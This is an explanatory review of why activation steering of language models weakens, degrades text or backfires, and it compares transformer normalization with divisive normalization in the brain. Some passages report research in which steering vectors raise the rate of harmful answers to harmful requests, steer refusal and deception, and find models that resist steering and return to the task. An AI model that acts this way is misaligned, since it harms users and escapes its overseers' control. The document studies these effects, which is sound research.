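# Internal gain control as a reason activation steering weakens or backfires

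## Activation steering and the gain control explanation

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, the intermediate values it computes between receiving a text and producing the next word. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and usually takes less data and computing than retraining. Researchers have used it to steer refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, among other behaviours (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*).

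Steering often works, but it fails in a few recurring ways. One possible reason is that language models have internal gain control. Gain is the factor that scales a signal before it reaches the next stage, and gain control is any mechanism that sets this factor according to the activity present. Neuroscientists describe gain control in many brain circuits as divisive normalization, in which the pooled activity of many cells divides each cell's response, so extra input produces less and less extra output. A similar mechanism in a language model could offset much of what a steering vector adds.

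*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) gives a simple example of steering. Without steering, a model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The experimenters then subtracted the model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love" and added the difference while the model processed the original prompt. The continuation became "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A steering vector can also introduce a topic. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, built one for Paris that steered a neutral story toward the Eiffel Tower while the text stayed fluent.

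Three failures need explaining:

- At low strength, nothing visible happens. The vector is there, but the text reads as it did before.
- At high strength, the text falls apart. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw cases in which the likeliest next token was a hyphen or a full stop, again and again. Fluency can suffer well before that point. When the experimenters in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on comments from the forum /pol/, the toxicity score fell only from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity (how surprising another model finds the text) rose from 19.3 to 48.0.
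- On some inputs the behaviour moves the wrong way, which is a backfire. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews earlier tests and finds that vectors with a positive average effect often have inconsistent, negligible or counterproductive effects on individual samples.

### How a transformer turns text into predictions

The language models in question are transformers, which first split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and look up a vector for each one. In Braun's illustration, the word "cat" becomes token number 1777, which selects a vector from a table the model learned in training. These vectors often have more than a thousand entries.

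The looked-up vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes how each layer adds to this vector twice, once from attention and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes scores over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a mixture of vectors from those positions, weighted by the scores. The MLP is a small network of artificial neurons that works on each position separately.

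In front of each part stands a normalization layer. It divides the token's vector by a measure of its size and then multiplies each coordinate by a weight that the model learned in training. If h is the stream at one position, a layer computes

a = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = a + MLP(Norm(a))

where attention also takes in the normalized vectors from earlier positions. Some models normalize again after these parts, as *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) notes. In the arrangement above, the division happens only on the side branches, and the stream itself passes on undivided. A vector that someone adds to the stream therefore stays there at full length unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. What each later layer receives is a scaled copy.

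After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens.

The exponential in the softmax explains some of the lack of visible effect at low steering strength, without requiring any mechanism that opposes the steering vector. A token whose logit is 5 below the leading token's is about 0.7 percent as likely as the leading token. If steering raises its logit by 2, it becomes about 5 percent as likely, a sevenfold increase, but someone who reads a handful of samples will probably still see no change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly point out that the probability of words related to a concept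 can rise but remain too low for those words to appear in sampled text.

### How steering works

The usual recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. One collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, runs the model on both sets, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 generated responses on each side, whereas the "Love" and "Hate" vector came from a single pair of words. Some researchers skip the subtraction and train v directly on an objective. In either case, steering then changes the stream at the chosen layer:

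h ← h + αv

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Most experimenters add the same vector at every token position, though some add it only at the last position.

A value of α means little without the norm, or length, of the stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that norms vary with depth and between model families, so one fixed α can be a negligible edit in one place and an overwhelming one in another. Wu and colleagues measured this in the Qwen3 family of models. The length of their unscaled steering vectors ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the length of the stream, with no clear relation to model size. Both papers therefore state strength as a fraction of the stream's own norm:

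h ← h + c‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is v rescaled to length one and c is the fraction. An experimenter who copies a working α to a new model without this correction may find that steering has become useless or destructive. That is a problem of units, and it is no sign that the model reacts to the addition.

### Three versions of the explanation

The idea that gain control weakens steering can mean at least three things, and they make different predictions.

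The **architectural version** of the explanation involves only the normalization layers, which divide the residual stream by a measure of its size. Adding a steering vector usually makes the stream longer, which increases the divisor, so every later layer receives a smaller copy of the vector than it would have with the old divisor. This follows from the transformer's design, regardless of what the model learned in training.

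Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, worked out how normalization affects a steering vector on its direct path through an attention head. The head contributes a fixed vector multiplied by a positive number that depends on the input, so normalization on this path can weaken the contribution but cannot reverse it. The architectural version of the gain control explanation therefore has trouble accounting for backfires, unless the reversal arises later in the model.

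The normalization explanation also has trouble accounting for weak steering. The divisor shrinks the stream's original content by the same factor as the added vector, so division alone does not shift the balance back toward the unsteered behaviour. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength α grows without limit, the logits approach those the normalized steering vector would produce by itself, and the prompt no longer matters. In their experiments at α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Normalization seems to explain incoherent text better than it explains text that does not change.

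An activation's length, or norm, still matters despite normalization. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) fixed the direction of the steered activation and varied only its norm. Task results hardly changed, but the fluency of the text changed a great deal, and larger norms helped most at high steering strengths. This is likely because later layers add their outputs to the unnormalized residual stream, and those additions change the direction of a longer vector less.

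In the **learned version**, trained weights set or raise the divisor, which could happen in two ways. The model might keep a few coordinates of the stream so large that they dominate its norm, which would make the divisor large whatever anyone adds. This would shrink every addition, but an experimenter can compensate by choosing a larger α. Or the model might have neurons that respond to extra activity by writing something that lengthens the stream further, so that the divisor rises by more than the addition alone would cause. Only this second mechanism would adjust to input as the brain's gain control does.

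The **broad version** covers any learned response that opposes the addition, including subtraction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a small example in which an early part of the model adds x to a logit, a later part that depends on it contributes −0.7x, and 0.3x remains. Division would have scaled down everything in the stream, but here the later part reduces only that contribution. A subtraction can also remove more than was added, so the broad version can accommodate backfires. However, it can accommodate nearly any other result too, and calling it gain control stretches the term.

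An output that opposes the steering vector is also weak evidence that the model learned to resist steering. Cheng and colleagues found one attention head in the model Gemma 2 2B that removed refusal-related content in response to a refusal vector. They suggest that the vector is inefficient because models may store many concepts in overlapping directions, so a vector that expresses a concept in some heads can express its opposite in others. On that reading, the head's opposing output is a side effect of the overlap, and no part of the model exists to resist steering.

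Some explanations don't involve the model counteracting the steering vector. Braun tested steering vectors on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality. They worked more reliably where the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way, and where the two groups were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. A vector that poorly matches this representation will have weak and sometimes reversed effects even if no layer counteracts it.

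### Three tests

To count as the cause of a steering failure, a gain control mechanism should pass three tests.

The **change test** requires the gain to change when the experimenter adds the vector. For a normalization layer, the experimenter compares the divisor at the same token with and without steering. A gain that is always low fails because it does not respond to the addition. A mechanism that only subtracts also fails, and this separates the broad version from the other two.

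Gain control can explain a weakened steering effect only if the gain falls enough to account for the loss. Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the residual stream and a tenth as long. By Pythagoras, adding it makes the stream half a percent longer, so the gain falls by half a percent. If the behaviour moved only half as far as expected, this drop explains almost none of the shortfall. If the vector is instead as long as the stream, the gain falls to 71 percent of its former value, and the explanation becomes more plausible.

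If gain control is weakening the steering, disabling it must restore the effect. In a restoration test, the experimenter leaves the steering vector in place, holds the gain at its unsteered value, and checks whether the intended behaviour becomes stronger. A random vector of the same length should not produce that behaviour under the same treatment. If it does, the experiment may only show that the model has been disturbed.

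The restoration test is the hardest to run. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) replaced the divisors in all of GPT-2's normalization layers at once with constant averages, which broke the model beyond repair. Averages may be a poor choice, though, because the first token and the end-of-text token have unusual divisors. A gentler method is to record every token's divisor in a normal run and reuse those values in the altered run, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did for GPT-2 small. Cheng and colleagues did the same with attention scores during steered generation. Before each new token, they ran the model without steering, stored the scores, and put them into the steered run. Replaying the divisors this way instead would provide a restoration test of the architectural version.

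### How far existing experiments go

No published study appears to have run all three tests on activation steering. Research on removing attention heads, a different intervention, comes closest to running all three.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of single heads with output from unrelated text and measured how far the rest of the model compensated, an effect called self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and its removal lowers that logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. Part of the repair came from the final normalization layer. For one head in Pythia-160M, removal reduced the layer's divisor on about 91 percent of the tokens where the head mattered most, so the gain rose and amplified what was left. Across models, the normalization layer made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a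 rough indication, because the ratios were so noisy that they had to cap them between 0 and 100 percent. They also froze all later parts of the model, compared runs in which the divisor could and could not change, and found compensation when it could change.

That comes close to passing all three tests, but the result does not necessarily apply to steering. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, whereas a steering vector may lengthen it by a little or a lot, depending on its size and angle. Even when heads are removed, normalization explains only part of the compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed a group of heads from GPT-2 small and measured the backup heads that take over their work. With every divisor fixed at its normal value, the backups kept about 81 percent of their increase in activity, so most of the compensation must have come from something other than rescaling.

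When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores while steering refusal in three models, the steering effect dropped by 8.83 percent on average. If changes in attention had been counteracting the vector, freezing the scores should have strengthened the effect. The normalization layers could still respond to the vector, so the experiment did not test the architectural version of the gain control explanation.

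Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, come closest to a restoration test of normalization in steering. They trained one steering vector at a time to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 averaged only 31.4 and 33.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 37.1 percent at layer 22 and 40.8 percent at layer 25. To find the cause, they trained new vectors at successive points between layers 24 and 25. A vector placed just after the normalization layer at the start of layer 25 recovered most of the loss, and they concluded that passing through this normalization limits the effect.

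The divisor may not explain the recovery. Sinii and colleagues did not measure the gain, and they trained a new vector at each point instead of moving the same one. Placing a vector after the normalization layer also bypasses that layer's learned weights, which could be small on exactly the coordinates that matter for the vector's effect. In addition, the vector enters the attention part of layer 25 without first joining the residual stream. Any of these differences could account for the recovery.

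*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial restoration test of the broad version. Models steered off topic sometimes broke off and returned to the task while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did so explicitly in 3.8 percent of cases. Switching off 26 features reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25 percent, which suggests that those features help to cause the recovery. The experiment does not establish whether they change a gain, subtract the vector, or work in some other way.

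## How the effect of steering changes with its strength

If gain control weakens steering, it should leave a trace in the response curve, which plots an effect of steering against the steering strength α. Researchers have plotted four such effects, and the curves have different shapes:

- The probability of a single next token, such as "happy".
- The presence of a concept, meaning how often the generated text expresses the intended idea. Another model usually judges this.
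- Cross-entropy, which measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary text from other writers. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to this number.
- Coherence, meaning how fluent and connected the steered model's own text is. These scores also usually come from another model.

A token can become less likely while the concept it expresses becomes more common, and a behaviour can seem to disappear because the text no longer makes sense. Either result could look like resistance to the steering vector, but both can occur without resistance.

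### A simplified model without normalization

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the first three curves for a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Its vocabulary is split into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept (in their example, lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters). Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely to come next when the context belongs to its concept.

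The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention, MLPs or normalization layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the softmax of Wh gives exactly the next-token probabilities in the data.

Steering replaces Wh with W(h + αv), which equals Wh + αWv. Every logit therefore moves along a straight line as α grows. When v is a difference of means, the slope of that line for a token z is its log-odds, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and that the softmax cancels:

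M(z) = (mean of log p(z) over contexts with the concept) − (mean of log p(z) over contexts without it)

A token that is 20 times as likely in joyful contexts as in the others has log-odds of about 3. In this model, M(z) is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator divides each token's weight by the pooled weight of all tokens, which looks a lot like divisive normalization. But this division happens at the output, after the model has finished its computation, and it leaves the steering vector's contribution to the logits at full size.

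### Why one token's probability rises and then falls

Suppose a model can continue "Today I feel" in only three ways. Without steering, it gives "tired" a probability of 90 percent, "happy" 9 percent and "ecstatic" 1 percent. The steering vector is for joy, and the log-odds of the three tokens are 0, 1 and 2. The formula then gives these percentages:

| α | "tired" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "happy" or "ecstatic" |
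|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 6.1 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 31.5 | 25.9 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 26.8 | 59.8 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 83.7 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 93.9 | 99.6 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at about 32 percent near α = 2.25 and then drops. At α = 5 it is lower than it was without steering, so an experimenter who tracked only this token might report a backfire. But the logit of "happy" keeps rising, because each unit of α adds 1 to it. Each unit also adds 2 to the logit of "ecstatic", which starts much lower and eventually overtakes it. At first "happy" gains probability from "tired", but past the peak it loses more to "ecstatic" than it gains.

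The slope of the curve makes the rule exact:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − M̄)

M̄ is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own log-odds are above this average. But steering shifts probability toward tokens with high log-odds, so the average keeps rising. In the example, it starts at 0.11 and reaches 1 at α = 2.25, where the probability of "happy" stops rising and starts to fall.

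Theorem 3.3 in the paper extends this to a vocabulary of any size. As α increases, the probability of tokens with the highest log-odds always rises, the probability of tokens with the lowest always falls, and the probability of every other token has exactly one peak. Tokens of the target concept peak at a higher α than tokens outside it. Tokens outside the concept can peak at a negative α, in which case positive steering only lowers their probability. The position of each peak also depends on the context, so an α that is right for one prompt may be too high for another.

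A probability that rises and then falls is not by itself evidence of gain control, because a model with no normalization layer produces the same curve. A better measurement is the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. In the example, the log ratio of "happy" to "tired" is −2.3 + α, a straight line. If something inside a model weakened the vector as α increased, the line would flatten. Attention and MLPs also respond nonlinearly to their inputs, so a flatter line would not show that normalization was the cause. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted changes in probability, which combine any flattening of this kind with the effect of competition between tokens.

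### Concept probability and cross-entropy in the simplified model

The last column of the table follows an S-shaped curve. Adding up the tokens of a concept removes the competition among them, and what remains is the concept's competition with everything else. If F is the total probability of the concept, then

dF/dα = F(1 − F) × (average log-odds inside the concept − average log-odds outside it)

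For the target concept, the difference in brackets is always positive, so F always rises. It rises slowly when F is close to 0 or 1, because F(1 − F) is then small. This is Theorem 3.6. If the difference were constant, F would be exactly a logistic function.

Both flat ends of the S can look like resistance. A concept that starts at 0.1 percent, with a constant difference of 1, needs an α of 4.6 to reach 9 percent, and another 4.6 brings it to 91 percent. Near the top, extra strength adds little simply because a probability cannot exceed 1.

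The probability of other concepts falls in one of two ways. If all of a concept's tokens have lower log-odds than the remaining tokens, its probability falls steadily as α rises. If none of its tokens has the highest or lowest log-odds, its probability goes to zero at both extremes of α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the second case as a return to the unsteered value, but their formula and proof give zero.

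For cross-entropy, Theorem 3.8 covers small strengths:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × (variance of the log-odds, averaged over contexts)

The increase in loss has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and near a minimum a small step in any direction raises the loss very little. In the three-token example, the loss rises by 0.0006 at α = 0.1 and by 0.0025 at α = 0.2, about four times as much, while the two joyful tokens go from 10 percent to 11.0 and then 12.2 percent. Because the benefit grows in proportion to α and the increase in loss grows with its square, weak steering can make joyful tokens more likely while adding little loss.

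Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This conclusion depends on assuming perfect training, because a model with room for improvement could in principle gain from a small amount of steering. Higher cross-entropy also partly reflects the intended change, because a model steered to be more joyful will predict neutral web text less well, even if everything it writes is fluent.

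### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then looked for the same curves in eleven real models, ranging from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. The real models also have normalization layers and attention, so a match shows that the curves still appear with these additions, but not what causes them.

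For single tokens, they traced how the probabilities of the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 had changed as steering strength increased. Most had risen and then fallen, and a few had risen throughout. Both patterns also appear in the simplified model, but it was less successful at identifying which tokens would dominate at high strength. Those tokens had the most extreme log-odds at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers. This is likely because the layers in between change what the vector contributes, so a mechanism missing from the simplified model could also be involved.

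The experimenters generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, classify whether each text expressed the concept. They describe the predicted S shape as "more often true than false". Steering toward joy gave cleaner curves than steering toward lying, and steering at early layers gave erratic ones. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again, which could suggest that the steered model counteracted the vector over part of the range. But when they steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the early rise came mostly from the judge counting texts with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. After they gave the judge examples of such near misses, most of the early rise disappeared, and so did the apparent dip.

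In all models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0, as predicted, and it levelled off at very large strengths, where the output no longer depends on the prompt. Softmax competition cannot explain this levelling off. In the simplified model, the loss would keep growing roughly in proportion to α, because the probability of every losing token keeps shrinking. The plateau is therefore much better evidence than the rise and fall of single-token probabilities that normalization shapes the response. But because the prompt no longer affects the output at these strengths, the plateau reveals little about steering that people would want to use.

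### How coherence falls

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements of coherence at increasing steering strengths in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and subtracted the original model's mean activations from the copy's. They added the resulting vectors to the first 16 of the original model's 64 layers and gave the steered model 313 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and they counted answers scoring above 50 as coherent.

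At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, with a mean coherence score of 94. At strength 3, 63 were coherent and the mean score was 26. At strength 5, 4 were coherent and the mean score was 4. The number of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 1 at strength 1 to 27 at strength 2 and 117 at strength 2.5, then fell to 40 at strength 3 and 0 at strength 5.

The model did not recover its safe behaviour under strong steering, although it seems to on the last count alone. Instead, some answers stopped making sense. One at strength 3 began with the same formatting tag four times in a row, and one at strength 5 began with a line break followed by end-of-text markers. Of the 63 answers at strength 3 that still made sense, 40 were harmful, so the vector still affected readable text. Those 63 may be the answers that steering disturbed least, so it is hard to say how strong the effect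 would have been on the others.

These values of α do not carry over to other experiments, since adding a vector at 16 layers changes the stream far more than adding it at one. Even the same α in the same model can produce very different results. Cao and colleagues built a second set of vectors from a copy of the model trained on secure code and added them at four middle layers with a strength of 3. All 313 answers were coherent and none were harmful. The secure-code vectors may have been shorter, or their direction less disruptive.

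In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 targets, including personality traits, pirates, deception, double spacing and Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20 at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. As the coefficient increased, expression of the target rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined, while coherence fell throughout and approached zero at the highest values. Over all trials, mean coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

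The gap between 49.3 and 88 probably overstates the harm from well-chosen steering. If the average covers the whole range of coefficients, it includes settings that nobody would use. The experiment also used only one steered model and one layer, and Bas and Novak suggest that other layers might work better for some behaviours.

Bas and Novak scored something different from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which may explain why they found a rise and fall rather than the S-shaped curve for concept presence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word related to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak asked how fully an answer showed the trait, and an incoherent answer can hardly show a trait such as support for veganism. The count in Cao and colleagues excludes incoherent answers by definition. A measured behaviour can therefore decline at high strength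 just because the text has become incoherent. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that stronger steering helped a minority of targets, mostly matters of formatting, since incoherent text can still be double-spaced.

Cross-entropy and coherence often worsen together, but not always. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that under uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B, cross-entropy rose and judged coherence fell at higher coefficients. With a compassion vector and two methods more controlled than uniform steering, cross-entropy fell as the coefficient rose.

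Steering reduces coherence more than prompting does, perhaps partly because it changes activations on the wrong tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared models' activations on each token of the same response with and without an instruction to behave in some way, such as sycophantically. The instruction changed the activations of some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas a constant steering vector is applied equally strongly to all of them. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a small function to choose the steering strength for each token from its activation. This outperformed existing steering methods, especially when they compared only highly coherent text. Some of the damage from strong steering therefore seems to come from applying the vector where it isn't needed, rather than from gain control.

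### The largest usable strength

Several groups state their limits on steering strength relative to the typical norm of the activations. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise when a user wanted acknowledgement rather than feedback. The model did so in 65 percent of 60 cases without steering, 82 percent when the added vector was half as long as the average activation, and 98 percent when it was equally long. At 1.5 times the average length, the text broke down.

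This result counts against the architectural version of the gain control explanation. At full length, a roughly perpendicular vector would have cut the gain to about 71 percent, yet the second half of the increase in strength had about as much effect as the first. Sixty cases are too few to rule out a moderate weakening, but gain control clearly did not stop the vector from working before the text collapsed.

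Other groups found lower limits or tested strengths below them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 of the typical activation scale. For each steering direction, the researchers kept the highest strength that left at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. In a first pass over 1,000 directions, they used 0.4, which they had found to be a good compromise for most directions.

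Some evidence suggests that larger models remain coherent at higher steering strengths. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) rescaled each steering vector to the average activation norm, then searched for the highest strength at which at least 8 of 10 outputs were coherent, averaging the results over three prompts. Smaller models generally had lower limits. Two judge models gave closely matching limits, with a correlation of 0.93, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the pattern. However, the statistical analysis left out the kind of training behind each vector, and the models came from different families, so something other than size may explain the difference.

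Models of similar size can need very different raw strengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) lists the ranges that an earlier method used for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: 3 to 4 for Mistral, 4 to 6 for Llama 3.1, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5 and 20 to 23 for Falcon. Much of this spread could come from differences in activation norm. Because of such differences, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested strengths up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model.

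The usable range can also be narrow. In *FineSteer* (2026), Llama3 improved steadily as the strength rose from 1.5 to 4.0. Qwen2.5 scored close to zero at 1.5, did reasonably well between 2.0 and 3.0, and deteriorated sharply above that. An experimenter who tested Qwen2.5 only at 1.5 and 4.0 would have seen steering fail both times and might have concluded that the model could not be steered.

The quality of the vector also affects the limit. When Bas and Novak built vectors for a vegan persona from more examples, the best coefficient was higher, and so was the coefficient at which the text collapsed. They attribute this to noise. A vector built from a few examples captures accidental differences between the texts along with the intended one, and a larger α amplifies both. With more examples, the accidental differences average out, so α can be larger before they ruin the text. However, the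 distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked across the 50 behaviours (r = −0.045).

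## Divisive normalization in the brain

Divisive normalization began as an explanation of how neurons respond in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, and many respond most strongly to stripes at one orientation. Experimenters show an animal a grating (a pattern of light and dark stripes) and count the electrical spikes a neuron fires per second.

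By the 1980s, researchers had found responses in the primary visual cortex (V1) that did not fit a model in which each neuron simply adds up its inputs. Beyond a moderate contrast, stronger gratings barely raised a neuron's firing rate, and a second grating could lower its response to the first. In *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, Heeger (1992) proposed that V1 neurons inhibit one another, scaling down each other's responses. This model explained considerably more of the data than the adding model did.

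### The normalization equation

In its standard form, the model gives the response R of unit j as

R_j = γ D_jⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ_k D_kⁿ)

D_j is the unit's drive, a weighted sum of the signals that reach it. The sum in the denominator runs over the normalization pool, the group of units whose drives count towards the divisor, usually including unit j itself. Researchers choose the other three values to fit their measurements:

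- γ sets the largest possible response.
- σ is the drive at which a unit on its own reaches half of that maximum. It also prevents division by zero when nothing drives the pool.
- n makes the curve steeper. In V1 it usually lies between 1 and 3.5, with an average of about 2.

When the pooled drive is small compared with σ, the denominator hardly changes, so there is almost no gain control. Once the pooled drive is much larger than σ, a unit's response depends almost entirely on its share of the total drive.

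Suppose units A and B form a pool, with γ = 1, σ = 1 and n = 2. If A has a drive of 2 and B has none, A responds at 4/(1 + 4) = 0.80. If B then receives a drive of 4, B responds at 16/(1 + 4 + 16) = 0.76 and A's response drops to 4/21 = 0.19, although A's own drive has not changed. An experimenter who doubles B's drive to 8 raises B's response only to 64/69 = 0.93 and nearly silences A, whose response falls to 4/69 = 0.06.

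The division scales both units' responses by the same factor. When B's drive is 4, B responds four times as strongly as A, which is the ratio of their squared drives.

The exponent separately reduces the response to weak inputs. With the same constants, a drive of 0.1 on its own produces a response of 0.01, and a drive ten times as large produces a response about fifty times as large. A weak input can therefore seem to do nothing even though the divisor has barely changed.

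Many variants of the equation give each unit in the pool its own weight, because some neighbours suppress a neuron more than others do. *Density Modeling of Images Using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli, 2015) describes a version that divides the plain drive by the square root of a constant plus the weighted squares. With all weights equal to 1, A would fall from 0.89 to 0.44 when B came on, a milder loss than in the standard form. *Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2016) treats layer normalization in artificial networks as the same operation with σ set to zero and the whole layer as the pool.

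### Saturation and suppression

The equation explains why responses level off as contrast rises. A grating's contrast c drives many neurons at once, so it raises the numerator and the denominator together:

R = γ cⁿ / (σⁿ + cⁿ)

Here γ also depends on how well the grating matches the neuron's preferred orientation.

When the grating is at a less preferred orientation, the neuron's response levels off at about the same contrast, but at a lower firing rate. If the neuron were simply reaching its maximum firing rate, the response should keep rising with contrast until it reached the same maximum. Something that depends on the contrast of the image must therefore be limiting the response.

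Suppression follows from the same equation. Suppose an experimenter lays a second grating, called a mask, at right angles over a grating that the neuron prefers. The mask doesn't drive this neuron, but it drives others in the pool, so its contrast appears only in the denominator:

R = γ c_testⁿ / (σⁿ + c_testⁿ + c_maskⁿ)

A stimulus can even excite a neuron when it appears alone and suppress the same neuron when it appears with another. Let stimulus 1 drive a neuron with weight 1 and stimulus 2 drive it with weight 0.2, and set n, γ and σ to 1:

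R = (c₁ + 0.2c₂) / (1 + c₁ + c₂)

At a strength of 4, stimulus 1 alone produces a response of 0.80, and stimulus 2 alone produces 0.16. Together they produce 0.53, because stimulus 2 adds 0.09 but reduces the contribution of stimulus 1 from 0.80 to 0.44.

Normalization could therefore make steering backfire. The total can fall if the steering vector enlarges the divisor enough to shrink the prompt's existing contribution, even where normalization cannot reverse the vector's own contribution, as on the direct path that Cheng and colleagues analysed.

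### Experiments that inject activity

The signal from a grating reaches V1 through the eye and the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, so some of the suppression could arise before the cortex. Showing a grating is also a poor parallel to activation steering, in which the experimenter adds activity partway through the computation. A better parallel is optogenetics, in which experimenters make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on or off with a laser.

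In *Optogenetic Activation of Normalization in Alert Macaque Visual Cortex*, Nassi, Avery and colleagues (2015) used light to activate neurons in V1 of two awake macaques. They targeted excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of the cells they connect to. When they checked the targeting in a third monkey, only 2 of 119 labelled neurons were inhibitory. If neurons just added up their inputs, the light should only have raised activity.

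Light alone changed the firing of 160 of 249 recorded units (single neurons or small groups), increasing it in 137 and decreasing it in 23. Nassi and colleagues attribute the decreases to inhibitory neurons that the excited neurons activated. They probably missed some decreases, because many neurons fired so rarely without light that a drop would have been hard to detect. As the light grew stronger, responses often followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off, as they do with contrast. Part of the levelling off could come from the light-sensitive protein itself.

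They then combined the light with gratings of different contrasts. For each of 93 units, they divided the response to the light and grating together by the sum of the responses to each alone. Simple addition would give a ratio of 1, but the median ratio was 0.67. The combined response fell short of the sum even when the separate responses were well below the unit's maximum, so a ceiling on firing cannot explain the result.

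Light raised the resting activity of 64 of these units. It also strengthened the response to at least one grating in 42 of the 64, but weakened the response to a grating in 11. Units that fired more with the light at low contrast typically showed a smaller increase at high contrast, and some fired less than they would have without it.

Sato, Häusser and Carandini (2014), in *Distal connectivity causes summation and division across mouse visual cortex*, triggered activity in one part of V1 and measured its effect in another. They used anaesthetized mice with light-sensitive neurons whose axons, or output fibres, reached the opposite hemisphere. Shining a laser on the far ends of these axons sent spikes backwards to the cell bodies, producing a burst of activity in a known region regardless of its other inputs.

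The mice meanwhile watched flickering noise. When the screen was blank, the burst raised firing at many distant sites. At contrasts of 25 or 50 percent, the same burst could lower firing at a site that it had activated before. Some sites showed no activation at all on a blank screen and still showed clear suppression at high contrast. Sato and colleagues described all of this with one equation:

R = (cⁿ + pλ) / (c₅₀ⁿ + cⁿ + qλ)

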